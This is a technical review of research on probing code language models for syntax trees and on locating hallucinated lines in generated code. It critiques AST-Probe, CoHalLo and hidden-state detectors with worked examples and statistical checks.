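Here d̂ is the predicted squared distance. A pair has zero loss if its two predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. If the first value should be larger but the predictions are 2 and 2.5, its loss is 1.5. The terms L_c and L_u turn the dot products into probabilities and penalize a low probability for the correct label. The last term is zero only if the rows of B are perpendicular and have length 1. Hernández López and colleagues gave it a high weight, λ = 5.

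### Results on three programming languages

The programs came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub. For each of Python, JavaScript and Go, the researchers used 20,000 samples to train the probes, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. They trained a separate probe for every layer of five models, all of which have 768-dimensional hidden states, and started with a 128-dimensional subspace.

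Four of the models were trained on code. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are 12-layer models that process a whole snippet at once, and GraphCodeBERT was also trained on *data flow*, the way values pass from one variable to another. CodeBERTa has only six layers. CodeT5 can also generate code, but the probe used only the half that processes the input. The fifth model, RoBERTa, was trained on English books and Wikipedia.

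One baseline uses CodeBERT's context-free embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer. The other passes these embeddings through layers with random weights.

The score compares the inner nodes of the predicted tree with those of the source tree. A node counts as correct if its label and token span are both right. *Precision* is the share of predicted nodes that are correct, *recall* is the share of true nodes that the probe found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. In the two-line example, suppose a probe found the block and the expression statement, mislabeled the assignment and missed the break statement. Its precision would be 2/3, its recall 2/4 and its F1 about 0.57.

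The table gives the F1 score at each model's best layer:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.7545 | 0.7196 | 0.8218 |
| CodeBERT | 0.7513 | 0.7186 | 0.8134 |
| CodeT5 | 0.7016 | 0.6706 | 0.7792 |
| RoBERTa (English text) | 0.6841 | 0.6580 | 0.7653 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.6679 | 0.6459 | 0.7846 |
| Randomly initialized layers | 0.3710 | 0.3642 | 0.4692 |
| Context-free embeddings | 0.3573 | 0.3658 | 0.4589 |

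AST-Probe predicts whole trees, but a typical one contains errors. Even for GraphCodeBERT, about a quarter of the nodes it predicts in Python are wrong, and it misses about a quarter of the true ones.

The scores peak in the middle layers. The best layer is the fourth or fifth for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and between the sixth and eighth for CodeT5. CodeBERTa also does best at its fourth or fifth layer, but it has only six layers, so its peak is nearer the end.

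### What the baselines rule out

In Python, AST-Probe's score on each baseline was less than half its score on CodeBERT. If the probe could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the tokens, it would have done well on the baselines too, so its success depends on something that the trained layers add. As with ELMo and English, the gap is best understood as a difference in how easily a simple probe can extract the tree, and by this standard the trees are clearly decodable.

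RoBERTa's score makes it less clear what the trained layers add. In Python, CodeBERT scores 0.38 more than the random layers. RoBERTa, which has essentially the same architecture, achieves 82% of that gain, and 83% and 86% of the corresponding gains in JavaScript and Go. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa can understand the syntax of code, but its training data gave it little opportunity to learn Python's grammar, apart from the occasional snippet on Wikipedia, and even less to learn Go's.

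More likely, training on any text teaches a model to track which tokens belong together, which brackets match and where phrases begin and end. The probe can then learn from 20,000 parsed functions how these general features correspond to the nodes of a Python tree. If so, most of CodeBERT's score may reflect the same features, and only the remaining 7 points or so in Python are evidence of something it learned from code.

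The baselines also don't show how well one could score using only superficial cues such as punctuation and position. A control task and a baseline that always predicts the same tree shape would both show how much of the score requires hidden states.

### Does a small subspace mean that models use it?

To estimate the size of the syntactic subspace, Hernández López and colleagues varied the number of rows in B from 8 to 512. For every model and language, the F1 score was highest with 64 or 128 of the 768 available dimensions (8 to 17%). They conclude that models "use a small part of their representation spaces to encode syntactic information", and write that the models "do not use too many resources to understand the language's syntax".

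The first statement is about storage, with "use" meaning roughly "set aside". It goes beyond the evidence because the best subspace size depends partly on the probe. The probe's matrix, B, can't shrink a direction that carries little syntax, so it must keep or discard each direction entirely. With all 768 dimensions, B rotates the hidden states and leaves every distance unchanged, so differences in meaning or wording affect the predicted tree as much as syntax does. The score therefore falls when the subspace is too large, as the researchers explain. The other dimensions might still contain syntax, such as a second copy of the tree, which the experiment did not look for.

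RoBERTa is a problem for the storage claim too. Its best subspace is about as small as CodeBERT's, but it is very unlikely to have dimensions dedicated to the grammar of Go. The small subspace seems to contain the features this probe uses, whatever purpose they serve in the model.

The second statement, about understanding, suggests that the models rely on the tree. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers never changed a hidden state or looked at a model's output. The direct test would be to erase the syntactic subspace and see whether the model's predictions change.

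Hernández López and colleagues suggest a different follow-up, checking whether models whose syntax trees the probe recovers more accurately also do better on coding tasks. They note that GraphCodeBERT beats CodeBERT on both measures, but its lead on Python trees is only 0.003. In the 32-model comparison on English grammar, correlations of this kind were weak.

Other researchers have nevertheless built on the encoding. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) argues that predicting the three vectors from a model's hidden states indicates that the model can represent a language's syntax, since only valid code has a syntax tree. This argument does not account for the probe's own contribution, which RoBERTa's score suggests is considerable. In CoHalLo, Jia and colleagues use the same three vectors to predict a tree that helps locate hallucinated lines.

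### Trees without a trained probe

One way to limit the probe's contribution is to recover trees without training a probe on parsed programs, as Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did in *What Do They Capture?* with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They measured how much neighboring tokens differ, either in their hidden states or in how they distribute their attention over the other tokens. They then split the code at the largest difference and repeated this on each side, as in rebuilding a tree from d.

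On Python, the resulting trees had an F1 score of 45.4 for CodeBERT and 51.3 for GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT's context-free embeddings scored 19.1, below the 26.4 of a rule that ignores the code and always splits off the first token. The trained models beat that rule without help from a probe, which is good evidence that they contain some tree structure. Their lead is probably a little inflated, because Wan and colleagues report the best results among many layers, attention heads and distance measures.

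These scores are not comparable with AST-Probe's because the trees have no labels and the metric represents each node by two tokens, one of which may be picked at random. Hernández López and colleagues criticize both features. They also suggest that attention gave better trees than hidden states because Wan and colleagues used all 768 dimensions of the hidden states, including those with little syntax.

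Wan and colleagues also trained an ordinary structural probe. The correlation between predicted and true distances in Python was 0.85 at CodeBERT's fifth layer and 0.86 at GraphCodeBERT's. Context-free embeddings already reached 0.60, so token identity alone predicts these distances fairly well.

### Punctuation, names and fine-tuning

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested simpler properties against stronger baselines. One linear probe predicts which of the 15 most common paths leads from the root of a Java syntax tree to a token. Its baseline always predicts the most common path for that token. A second probe predicts the depth of the whole tree, and its baseline uses only the length of the code. The probes beat both baselines on all the models, again mostly in the middle layers. On PLBART, a code model that reads and generates programs, the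 path probe was wrong only about 1% of the time.

RoBERTa did well with AST-Probe, but the text-trained BERT did worse than every code model on both tasks. BERT's result supports the view that training on code adds syntactic information, although BERT and RoBERTa are different models and were tested on different tasks.

Troshin and Chirkova then replaced all names in the code with placeholders such as `var1` before giving it to PLBART. This hardly affected the syntax probes, whereas scores fell sharply in the similar nonsense-word test for English. The difference suggests that probes for code depend less on the meanings of words. However, the code test is milder, because code models have probably seen many variables called `var1`.

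Masking the punctuation lowered the scores much more and brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. A good probe score may therefore largely reflect how well the model keeps track of punctuation. This does not show that the model lacks syntax, because brackets and semicolons mark much of a Java program's structure and a real parser needs them too. The masked programs were also unlike anything in the model's training data, which may also have lowered the scores.

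Fine-tuning provides some indirect evidence about whether models use the syntax that probes recover. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART on different tasks. Its hidden states lost almost no information about code when the task was translating Python to Java, and lost the most when the task was classifying code as defective or as a duplicate of other code. Apparently a model can learn to classify code while syntax becomes harder to decode from its hidden states. Troshin and Chirkova suspect that these classifiers rely on spurious features. This is relevant to hallucination detectors, which also classify code.

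In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with CodeSSM, a state space model of similar size trained on the same amount of data. After both were fine-tuned to infer the types of variables, CodeSSM's hidden states had lost syntactic information, especially about nearby tokens, while the transformer's had gained some. The transformer also did better on the task. This would make sense if inferring types requires syntax, but the comparison can't establish that it does, because the models also differ in architecture.

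### Relations that code models may fail to encode

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They argue that models encode relations among keywords and punctuation, and relations among *identifiers* (the names of variables and functions), but not relations between the two groups. For example, the keyword `if` and the variable `ready` are two edges apart in the tree for `if ready:` but three edges apart in the tree for `if ready == done:`. A model that tracks the structure should distinguish these cases.

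DirectProbe groups the hidden states of token pairs with the same label into clusters that do not overlap, then gives each new pair the label of the nearest cluster, without training a classifier. For pairs of a keyword and an identifier, the task was to predict their distance in the syntax tree, from 2 to 6. With GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy was 79% at distance 2, 68% at distance 3 and 49% at distance 6. For CodeGen, a generator with 3.7 billion parameters, accuracy at the same distances was 68%, 68% and 60%.

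These accuracies are far from perfect, but random guessing among five distances would be right only 20% of the time, so "poorly decodable" is a fairer description than "not encoded". The figures also come from the last layer, which probably contains less syntax than the middle layers, where other probes work best.

Anand and colleagues also challenge linear probes in general. A linear probe could separate the labels if each formed a single cluster, but they report that all the models needed more clusters than labels, usually about twice as many, and conclude that hidden states encode syntax nonlinearly. However, for the distances between keywords and identifiers, four of the eight models they list needed exactly five clusters for the five labels. Where a model does need extra clusters, this rules out only a perfect linear probe, so it is compatible with AST-Probe's F1 of about 0.75.

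Syntax was generally harder to decode from the larger models in the study than from the smaller ones, although the larger models write code very well. Anand and colleagues attribute this success to memorization and shortcuts, but it is at least as plausible that large models store syntax in a form this method recovers poorly. Without an intervention, we can't tell from a low score which explanation is right.

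### Probes of current models

Most of these experiments used models with a few hundred million parameters that read a whole program at once. Current code generators are *decoder* models, which process text from left to right, and most are far larger. Few published studies probe them for syntax trees, and none seems to recover whole labeled trees from a recent large decoder, as AST-Probe does for older models.

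Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, tested StarCoder and CodeLlama, two earlier families of large decoders. These models revealed little more than small models did about which parts of a program belong together, and less about the syntactic role of each token. Ma and colleagues also object to probes that equate closeness in the tree with closeness between hidden states. In one function, CodeBERT's hidden state for a variable `a` was closer to another occurrence of `a`, four edges away, than to a variable `b` only two edges away. But they measured distances between complete hidden states, where one would expect two occurrences of the same name to be close, and B is meant to remove such similarities.

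The most recent evidence comes from *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the type of syntax-tree node a token belongs to, such as a function definition or a `for` statement. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, then rose again towards the output. They suggest that the middle layers represent what a program does in a more abstract form, and that the later layers restore the syntax needed to write code.

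This is the reverse of AST-Probe's peak in the middle layers, but the two results may not conflict. A token often reveals its node type by itself, as `for` and `def` do, and the earliest layers have changed the token's own vector the least. Recovering a whole tree also requires information about how tokens relate to one another, which the model has to build up over several layers. A comparison with context-free embeddings would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the tokens alone.

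Applying AST-Probe to a decoder would also raise a problem that did not arise with CodeBERT, because a decoder's hidden states cannot depend on later tokens. Suppose a line of Python begins with `(price`. The lowest node containing `(` and `price` is a parenthesized expression if a closing bracket comes next, but a tuple if a comma comes next. AST-Probe predicts the node's label from the hidden states of these two tokens, so it would get some labels wrong even if the decoder tracked syntax perfectly. A fair test would therefore score only the parts of the tree that the preceding text determines.

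## CoHalLo: using the recovered tree to find hallucinated lines

A classifier can flag a program as containing a hallucination without showing where it is, so a programmer has to read the whole program. CoHalLo, which Jia and colleagues published in December 2025, is meant to narrow the search. It rebuilds a syntax tree from the classifier's hidden states with AST-Probe's method, then uses the tree to rank the program's lines from most to least suspicious.

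### From a judgment to a ranking

The system works in four steps:

1. **Train a detector.** Jia and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained code model to classify whole programs as hallucinated or not. They tried CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, a 12-layer code model.
2. **Rebuild a tree.** A probe modeled on AST-Probe produces the predicted tree from the detector's hidden states.
3. **Compare it with the source tree.** An ordinary parser builds the source tree from the same code. CoHalLo checks, for each subtree of the predicted tree, whether it also occurs in the source tree.
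4. **Score the lines.** Each matching subtree adds 1 point to every token it contains, or 1.5 points if its top node is a control-flow structure, such as an `if` statement, a loop or exception handling. A token inside several matching subtrees collects points from all of them. The score of a line is the sum over its tokens, and the line with the highest score comes first.

The detector reads at most 510 tokens of code, so any line after that point gets no score at all.

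CoHalLo uses a stricter definition of a match than AST-Probe. Hernández López and colleagues count a node as correct if its label and token span are right, regardless of the nodes below it. Jia and colleagues also require the list of nodes inside each subtree, read from the top down and from left to right, to match. A single wrong label therefore prevents a match for every subtree that contains it, up to the root of the program. If a probe got each node right 75% of the time, independently, a subtree with three inner nodes would match 42% of the time and one with ten only 6%. Real errors probably cluster, which would let more of the large subtrees match, but small ones must still supply many of the points.

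The probe reads only the detector, which did not write the code, so it can't show what a generator understood. Jia and colleagues nevertheless suggest at one point that it can reveal gaps in syntactic comprehension during code generation.

### Scoring three lines by hand

Suppose that shipping costs 5 but is free for orders above 50, and that a generator writes:

```
cost = 4
if order > 50:
    cost = 0
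```

The first line is wrong. Tree-sitter, the parser that AST-Probe uses, builds this source tree:

```
module
├── expression_statement
│   └── assignment
│       ├── cost
│       ├── =
│       └── 4
└── if_statement
    ├── if
    ├── comparison_operator
    │   ├── order
    │   ├── >
    │   └── 50
    ├── :
    └── block
        └── expression_statement
            └── assignment
                ├── cost
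                ├── =
                └── 0
```

If the probe recovers this tree perfectly, every subtree matches. Each token in the first line then gets one point from the module, one from the expression statement and one from the assignment.

| Line | Points for each token | Line score |
|---|---|---|
| `cost = 4` | 3 for each of the three tokens | 9 |
| `if order > 50:` | 2.5 for `if` and `:`, 3.5 for the other three | 15.5 |
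| `cost = 0` | 5.5 for each of the three tokens | 16.5 |

CoHalLo would rank the faulty line last. The first and third lines have the same form, and the third scores higher only because it is inside an `if` statement. Replacing the 4 with a 5 would fix the program without changing any of the scores, as long as the probe still recovered the tree.

Now suppose the probe mislabels the comparison. The comparison no longer matches, and neither do the `if` statement and the module, because both contain it. The first line keeps 6 points and the third keeps 9, but the second drops to zero, which makes the line where the probe failed the least suspicious.

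Jia and colleagues say the opposite in their conclusion, where they write that discrepancies between the two trees reveal the code that the model misunderstands. But their algorithm gives no points for a discrepancy. Elsewhere in the paper they explain the method in terms of matches, arguing that the structures preserved in the hidden states are the ones that matter to the detector. The two explanations lead to roughly opposite rankings, so the results can't support both. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, they provide no evidence that discrepancies are a sign of faults.

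### The programs and the detector

Jia and colleagues took 500 problems from HumanEval and APPS, two standard collections of programming tasks. Six models (CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-16B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-V2.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each wrote five answers per problem, for a total of 15,000 programs. Twenty annotators, averaging more than three years of programming experience, worked in pairs to check the programs, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators marked 6,683 programs, or 45%, as hallucinated and noted the faulty lines.

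The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. GraphCodeBERT was the best detector, with precision, recall and F1 all at 0.8623. CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.850 and CodeT5 had 0.8492. Labeling every program as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 0.62 if 45% of the test programs were hallucinated.

UniXcoder's reported F1 (0.8466) is higher than both its precision (0.8263) and its recall (0.8364), which is impossible because F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The numbers were probably entered in the wrong columns, since they are consistent if the precision is 0.8466, the recall 0.8263 and the F1 0.8364.

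A more serious concern is that the detectors may have learned something other than how to find hallucinated lines. Each problem has 30 answers, and Jia and colleagues don't mention keeping all the answers to one problem in the same part of the data. If they split the programs at random, the training data would include other answers to nearly every test problem. A detector could then do well by learning which problems the generators usually get wrong. It could also learn to recognize the style of the weaker generators.

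The detector is especially likely to rely on such shortcuts because its input seems to be the code alone, without the task description. Nothing in `cost = 4` indicates that shipping should cost 5. An F1 of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that the detector can sort these particular programs, but not that it does so by examining the faulty lines.

### How well the ranking works

Jia and colleagues measure localization in several ways. Top-k accuracy is the share of programs with at least one faulty line among the first k in the ranking. *Code-line-level Bugginess Identification* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the number of *initial false alarms* as the number of correct lines a developer has to inspect before reaching the first faulty one.

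These scores mean little without knowing how a random order would do, which depends on the length of the programs and the number of faults. If m of a program's n lines are faulty, then a random order gives

Top-k accuracy = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

initial false alarms = (n − m) / (m + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lines out of n. The table compares the results for GraphCodeBERT with a random order in two hypothetical programs, each with three faulty lines:

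| Measure | CoHalLo | Random order, 20 lines | Random order, 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 42.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Top-3 | 61.5% | 40% | 21% |
| Top-5 | 73.6% | 60% | 34% |
| Top-10 | 83.3% | 89% | 59% |
| Initial false alarms | 5.73 | 4.25 | 9.25 |

CoHalLo's first choice is right 42.5% of the time, which is clearly better than chance in either case. Its Top-10 accuracy is higher, but it would be worse than chance if all the programs had 20 lines. On initial false alarms, CoHalLo beats a random order only if programs with three faults have more than about 26 lines.

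Jia and colleagues don't report how long the programs are. Their scores suggest that there were 174 test programs, because all the Top-k accuracies, for all four detectors, are multiples of 1/174 to within rounding. For example, 0.4253 is 74/174. With 174 programs, the Top-1 accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35 to 50%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the programs may be answers to the same problems.

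Two other measures pool the lines of all the programs. With GraphCodeBERT, the top-ranked 1% of the code contains 5.3% of the faulty lines, and a reader has to check 15.5% of the code to find 20% of them. With a random order, these figures would be about 1% and 20%.

The scores for the first 1% are all multiples of 1/588, so there were probably 588 faulty lines, or 3.4 per program. GraphCodeBERT's 5.3% then corresponds to 31 lines. With CodeBERT, the first 1% contained 34 faulty lines, so the whole test set must have at least 3,400 lines, or about 20 per program. The average program is probably a good deal longer, since this minimum assumes that every line in the first 1% was faulty. So CoHalLo's later choices are probably somewhat better than chance too, but we can't tell how much better from the published figures.

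The first 1% of the code in CoHalLo's pooled ranking contains 5.3% of the faulty lines. If both pooled measures use the same ranking, the next 14.5% of the code contains another 14.7% of the faulty lines, almost exactly what a random order would find. CoHalLo's advantage up to that point would then come from a small group of very suspicious lines at the top of the ranking. The result is nearly the same for the other three detectors. The order within a single program could still be useful, since scores from programs of different size and depth are hard to compare.

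The test set seems surprisingly small. The detectors' recall scores are all multiples of 1/167, which suggests that the detection test had 167 hallucinated programs, close to the 174 in the localization test. A tenth of the 6,683 annotated programs would be 668, so the experiments apparently used only about a quarter of the data. A filtering step that Jia and colleagues mention in passing may explain the difference.

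With so few programs, the differences between detectors are hard to interpret. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT tie on Top-1 accuracy, and UniXcoder has the best Top-10 accuracy (84.5%). CodeT5 has the lowest Top-1 accuracy (37.9%), but by that measure it is correct on only eight fewer programs than the best detector.

The abstract says that CoHalLo outperforms baseline methods, but the December 2025 version gives no results for any baseline. It mentions four research questions but lists only two, one about the detectors' accuracy and one about how the choice of detector affects localization. The baseline comparison may have been in a longer draft.

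### Does the surviving syntax reflect the judgment?

Jia and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning on hallucination labels teaches the detector the syntactic features that matter for its predictions. The syntax that a probe can still recover after fine-tuning should then be the syntax that matters for those predictions, and the lines that contain it should be the ones that led to them.

One problem is that the scoring rule ignores the detector's judgment. Swapping the two labels in the detector's final layer would reverse every judgment but leave the hidden states unchanged. The probe would then rebuild the same tree and every line would keep its score, so the scores can't explain why the detector flagged a program rather than calling it correct.

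Jia and colleagues could reply that the judgment shaped the hidden states during fine-tuning. That would help only if fine-tuning made the relevant parts of the tree easier for a probe to recover, or the other parts harder. But AST-Probe already recovered much of the tree from CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 without any fine-tuning. Many of the subtrees that earn points in CoHalLo would probably match even if the detector had never been trained on hallucinations.

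Fine-tuning evidently removed little syntactic information from the fourth encoder, UniXcoder. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) probed the encoder before and after fine-tuning it for code search, the task of finding code that matches an English description. Their syntax probe receives a piece of code and a syntax tree without the text at its leaves, and predicts whether the two belong together. It was right 95.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 95.1% afterwards, compared with 64.7% for random representations.

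Another result supports the argument for reliance somewhat better. Shi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a program's cyclomatic complexity, which measures how much its control flow branches. The probe's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 62.2% after fine-tuning. They suggest that code search relies on syntax but makes little use of control flow, which would explain why fine-tuning preserved syntactic information and weakened information about control flow.

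Their other experiments make this interpretation less plausible for syntax. They fine-tuned UniXcoder on five different tasks and compared its hidden states before and after. In the bottom nine layers, the similarities between programs hardly changed on any task, with correlations above 0.8. Large changes occurred only in the top two layers, well above layers 4 to 7, which the syntax probe relied on most.

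Shi and colleagues froze the bottom eight layers during fine-tuning, and the model did just as well at code search and at detecting duplicate code (an F1 of 0.95 with and without freezing). Any syntax a probe finds in the frozen layers comes entirely from pretraining, because fine-tuning could not change them. The model may use some of this syntax, but its presence after fine-tuning is no evidence either way.

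Hallucination detection could differ from these tasks, and the argument would be stronger for a probe on the top layers, where fine-tuning changes more. However, in Troshin and Chirkova's experiments, PLBART lost more information about code when fine-tuned for classification than for other kinds of tasks. They also trained models with the same architecture on each task without pretraining. Probes usually recovered much less about code from the hidden states of these models, sometimes little more than from simple baselines. A model can apparently learn to classify code without encoding much of the syntax that probes test for.

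A detector could also encode syntax that is useless for its task, just as the sentence models of Ravichander and colleagues encoded tense even when it was irrelevant to the task.

### Long lines, nested lines and control flow

If the recovered tree doesn't reflect the detector's judgment, the scoring rule may explain why the line CoHalLo ranks first is faulty in 42.5% of programs. When the predicted tree is accurate, a line's score is roughly its number of tokens times the number of structures around each token, with a bonus for control flow. Long, deeply nested lines therefore rank first, whatever information the detector uses. The detector affects the ranking only through the probe's errors, and each error can only lower a score.

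Such lines may well contain more faults. Guo and colleagues examined defective files in one version of ActiveMQ, a messaging system written in Java. The faulty lines averaged 5.1 tokens, compared with 3.3 for the other lines. The faulty lines also contained more function calls (1.2 compared with 0.4), and 24% of them had a control-flow keyword such as `if` or `for`, compared with 14% of the other lines.

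Based on these observations, Guo and colleagues designed a deliberately simple method called GLANCE. It first selects the files most likely to contain defects, in one variant just by their length. Within each file, it then gives every line the score

number of tokens × (number of function calls + 1)

and moves all lines with a control-flow keyword to the front. Ranking the lines requires no training. On 142 releases of 19 Java projects, GLANCE did about as well as existing line-level methods or better.

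One of those methods, LineDP, resembles CoHalLo in outline. It trains a classifier to recognize defective files, uses a standard explanation technique to find the tokens that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, and ranks lines by how many of these tokens they contain. A rule based on length and keywords could compete with LineDP, which shows how easily a ranking can seem to benefit from what a classifier has learned.

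The result may not carry over to CoHalLo. The faults in the Java projects were mostly in much larger programs, and developers had already found and fixed them, whereas CoHalLo ranks lines in short Python solutions written by language models. The two rules also treat control flow differently. GLANCE promotes only the line with the keyword, so it would put `if order > 50:` first in the shipping example, while CoHalLo put `cost = 0` first because it gives the extra points to every token inside the structure.

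More recent work suggests that simple features are still useful. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Line Level Software Defect Prediction*, compared eight neural models on 32 datasets from nine software projects. No model was best on every measure. Adding handcrafted features significantly improved the models' predictions, so their learned representations evidently did not already capture all the useful information in these features. Any system that ranks lines using hidden states should therefore be shown to beat a ranking based on such features alone.

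### The missing comparisons

Four comparisons would show how much each part of CoHalLo contributes. All of them keep the test programs and the marked lines the same:

| Change to CoHalLo | What it would mean if the ranking stayed as good |
|---|---|
| Use the source tree as the predicted tree | The detector's hidden states add nothing |
| Probe the encoder before fine-tuning | Training on hallucinations adds nothing to the ranking |
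| Rank lines by length alone | Neither the tree nor the detector adds much |
| Give control flow 1 point instead of 1.5 | The bonus is unnecessary |

Using the source tree is easiest because it requires only a parser. Every subtree then matches, as in the first version of the shipping example. This might even improve the ranking, since the probe's errors would no longer lower lines' scores for reasons unrelated to their faults. If the ranking were about as good, CoHalLo would still be a usable way to find faulty lines, but it wouldn't need a detector or a probe.

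It would also be useful to repeat these comparisons on other data. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues built another dataset with hallucinations marked line by line and used it to train a detector based on a language model's internal states.

If the tree from the fine-tuned detector instead gave clearly better rankings than the source tree, the detector's hidden states would contain information about where the faults are. For instance, the detector might encode syntax more accurately around suspicious code, so that more subtrees match there. That would justify using the probe for localization, but it would not show whether the detector's judgment depends on this syntax.

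Testing the explanation would require intervening on the detector. For a program classified as hallucinated, researchers could erase the syntax of the highest-scoring lines from the detector's hidden states, run the remaining layers and check whether the classification changes. They would also need to make equally large changes to low-scoring lines for comparison. If the classification depended on the syntax that CoHalLo highlights, erasing that syntax should have a much larger effect than changing the low-scoring lines. Researchers have edited syntax inside fine-tuned English BERT models in a similar way, but Jia and colleagues report no intervention on their detectors.

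## Finding hallucinated lines from hidden states without a syntax tree

CoHalLo's tree may add little to its ranking, and other researchers don't use one. They train a detector to predict directly from hidden states which lines, or which programs, are wrong. They also take those hidden states from the generator, whereas CoHalLo takes them from a separate classifier. The generator's input includes the task description, so its hidden states may encode that shipping should cost 5, which no one could learn from the line `cost = 4` alone.

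### Labels from comparing two programs

Training such a detector requires many programs with labeled faults. *Collu-Bench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains incorrect programs written by language models, together with correct solutions to the same problems. Its labels mark only the point where a program first goes wrong, and everything after that point counts as hallucinated.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used this collection to label individual lines. They ran `diff`, a standard tool that lists the lines to remove and add to turn one text into another, and labeled as hallucinated every line that `diff` would remove from the generated program. Where `diff` would only add lines, they labeled the next line of the generated program, since a missing line can't carry a label.

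In the shipping example, suppose the correct solution differs only in its first line, `cost = 5`. The method then labels only `cost = 4` as hallucinated. If the generator had left out the first line, the method would instead label `if order > 50:`. But if the correct solution were the single line `cost = 0 if order > 50 else 5`, `diff` would remove all three generated lines, and the method would label them all as hallucinated.

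Such false labels are common. In one of the paper's examples, the method marks several correct lines because two equivalent programs use different names for a variable, `sum` and `num`. For one generator, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the researchers also labeled the test programs by hand. Compared with these hand labels, the `diff` labels had an F1 of 0.73, random labels had 0.51, and labels from the language model GPT-5.2 had 0.95.

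### A small transformer that reads the generator

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained detectors for CodeLlama-7B, three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and the general-purpose Llama 3 8B. The programs are either Python functions written from a description or repairs to faulty Java functions.

The generator itself stays unchanged. For each token, the detector receives hidden states from a few layers, the attention that the token pays to the tokens just before it, and the generator's highest next-token probabilities. A small transformer combines these features across the prompt and the program. The score of a line s is

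U(s) = σ(MLP((1/|s|) Σₜ T(t)))

where T(t) is the transformer's output for token t, the sum runs over the |s| tokens of the line, MLP is a small network and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for hallucinated lines and towards 0 for the others. With 100 to 300 million parameters, the detector is far more powerful than a linear probe. It lengthens the generator's running time by 10 to 30%.

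The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall as the threshold for flagging a line falls. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of lines that are hallucinated.

| Detector | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.303 |
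| CodeBERT, reading the code | 0.539 | 0.359 | 0.339 | 0.471 |
| Simple neural network on hidden states | 0.669 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.735 |
| Transformer on hidden states | 0.697 | 0.572 | 0.590 | 0.756 |
| Transformer on all three features | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.811 |

The hidden states clearly help. The transformer matters less, since its lead over the simple network is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.07. The two are about equal on Llama 3 8B, and the full version does slightly worse on the 33B model.

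CodeBERT apparently received only the code, while the generator's hidden states also reflect the task. This difference could explain the gap between CodeBERT and the other detectors, so the gap is not enough to conclude that the generator's hidden states encode its mistakes. A fairer comparison would give an outside model both the task and the code.

The noisy labels may also inflate the gap. When Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained and tested the detectors for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with GPT-5.2's labels, the full transformer's score fell from 0.606 to 0.499, and CodeBERT's only from 0.359 to 0.340. The researchers emphasize that the ranking of the methods did not change, but some of the transformer's lead may have come from predicting the quirks of `diff`.

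They also used the highest line score in a function to decide whether the whole function was faulty. With a threshold of 0.5, this was right for 123 of 205 functions (60%), compared with 58% for calling every function correct. Another threshold might do better, but a detector can evidently rank lines well above chance and still do poorly at detecting whether a program contains a fault.

The paper's abstract mentions "particular promise" for self-correction in coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and revise code. But the paper reports no experiments with agents, and its conclusion lists this use as future work. At the 0.5 threshold, an agent that rewrote every flagged function would have rewritten 36 of the 119 correct ones.

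### PtTrust: reading the end of each line

Labeling lines by hand takes a lot of work, so Huang and Nishikino (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, designed PtTrust to learn mostly from unlabeled code. It uses hidden states from one early layer of each of three models, Code Llama-34B, StarCoder2-15B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It takes them only at the newline token that ends each line, because that token's hidden state can carry information about everything up to that point.

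PtTrust first trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state s as a list z with only a few nonzero entries and then tries to rebuild s from z:

z = TopK(W(s − b) + c)

ŝ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c to make ŝ close to s and to push apart the lists for correct and faulty versions of a line. Where no faulty version exists, the researchers create one by swapping or deleting lines. A small network then learns to rank lines from z, using labeled answers to 368 Python problems.

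The tests cover only programs already known to be wrong. The table gives the share of a program's faulty tokens that lie in the top-ranked line. The second number in each cell is for a training-free method that ranks lines by *uncertainty*, which is 1 minus the average probability the generator gave to the tokens it wrote.

| Generator | Code editing | Translation between Python and Java | Java repair |
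|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 0.349 / 0.256 | 0.223 / 0.040 | 0.287 / 0.262 |
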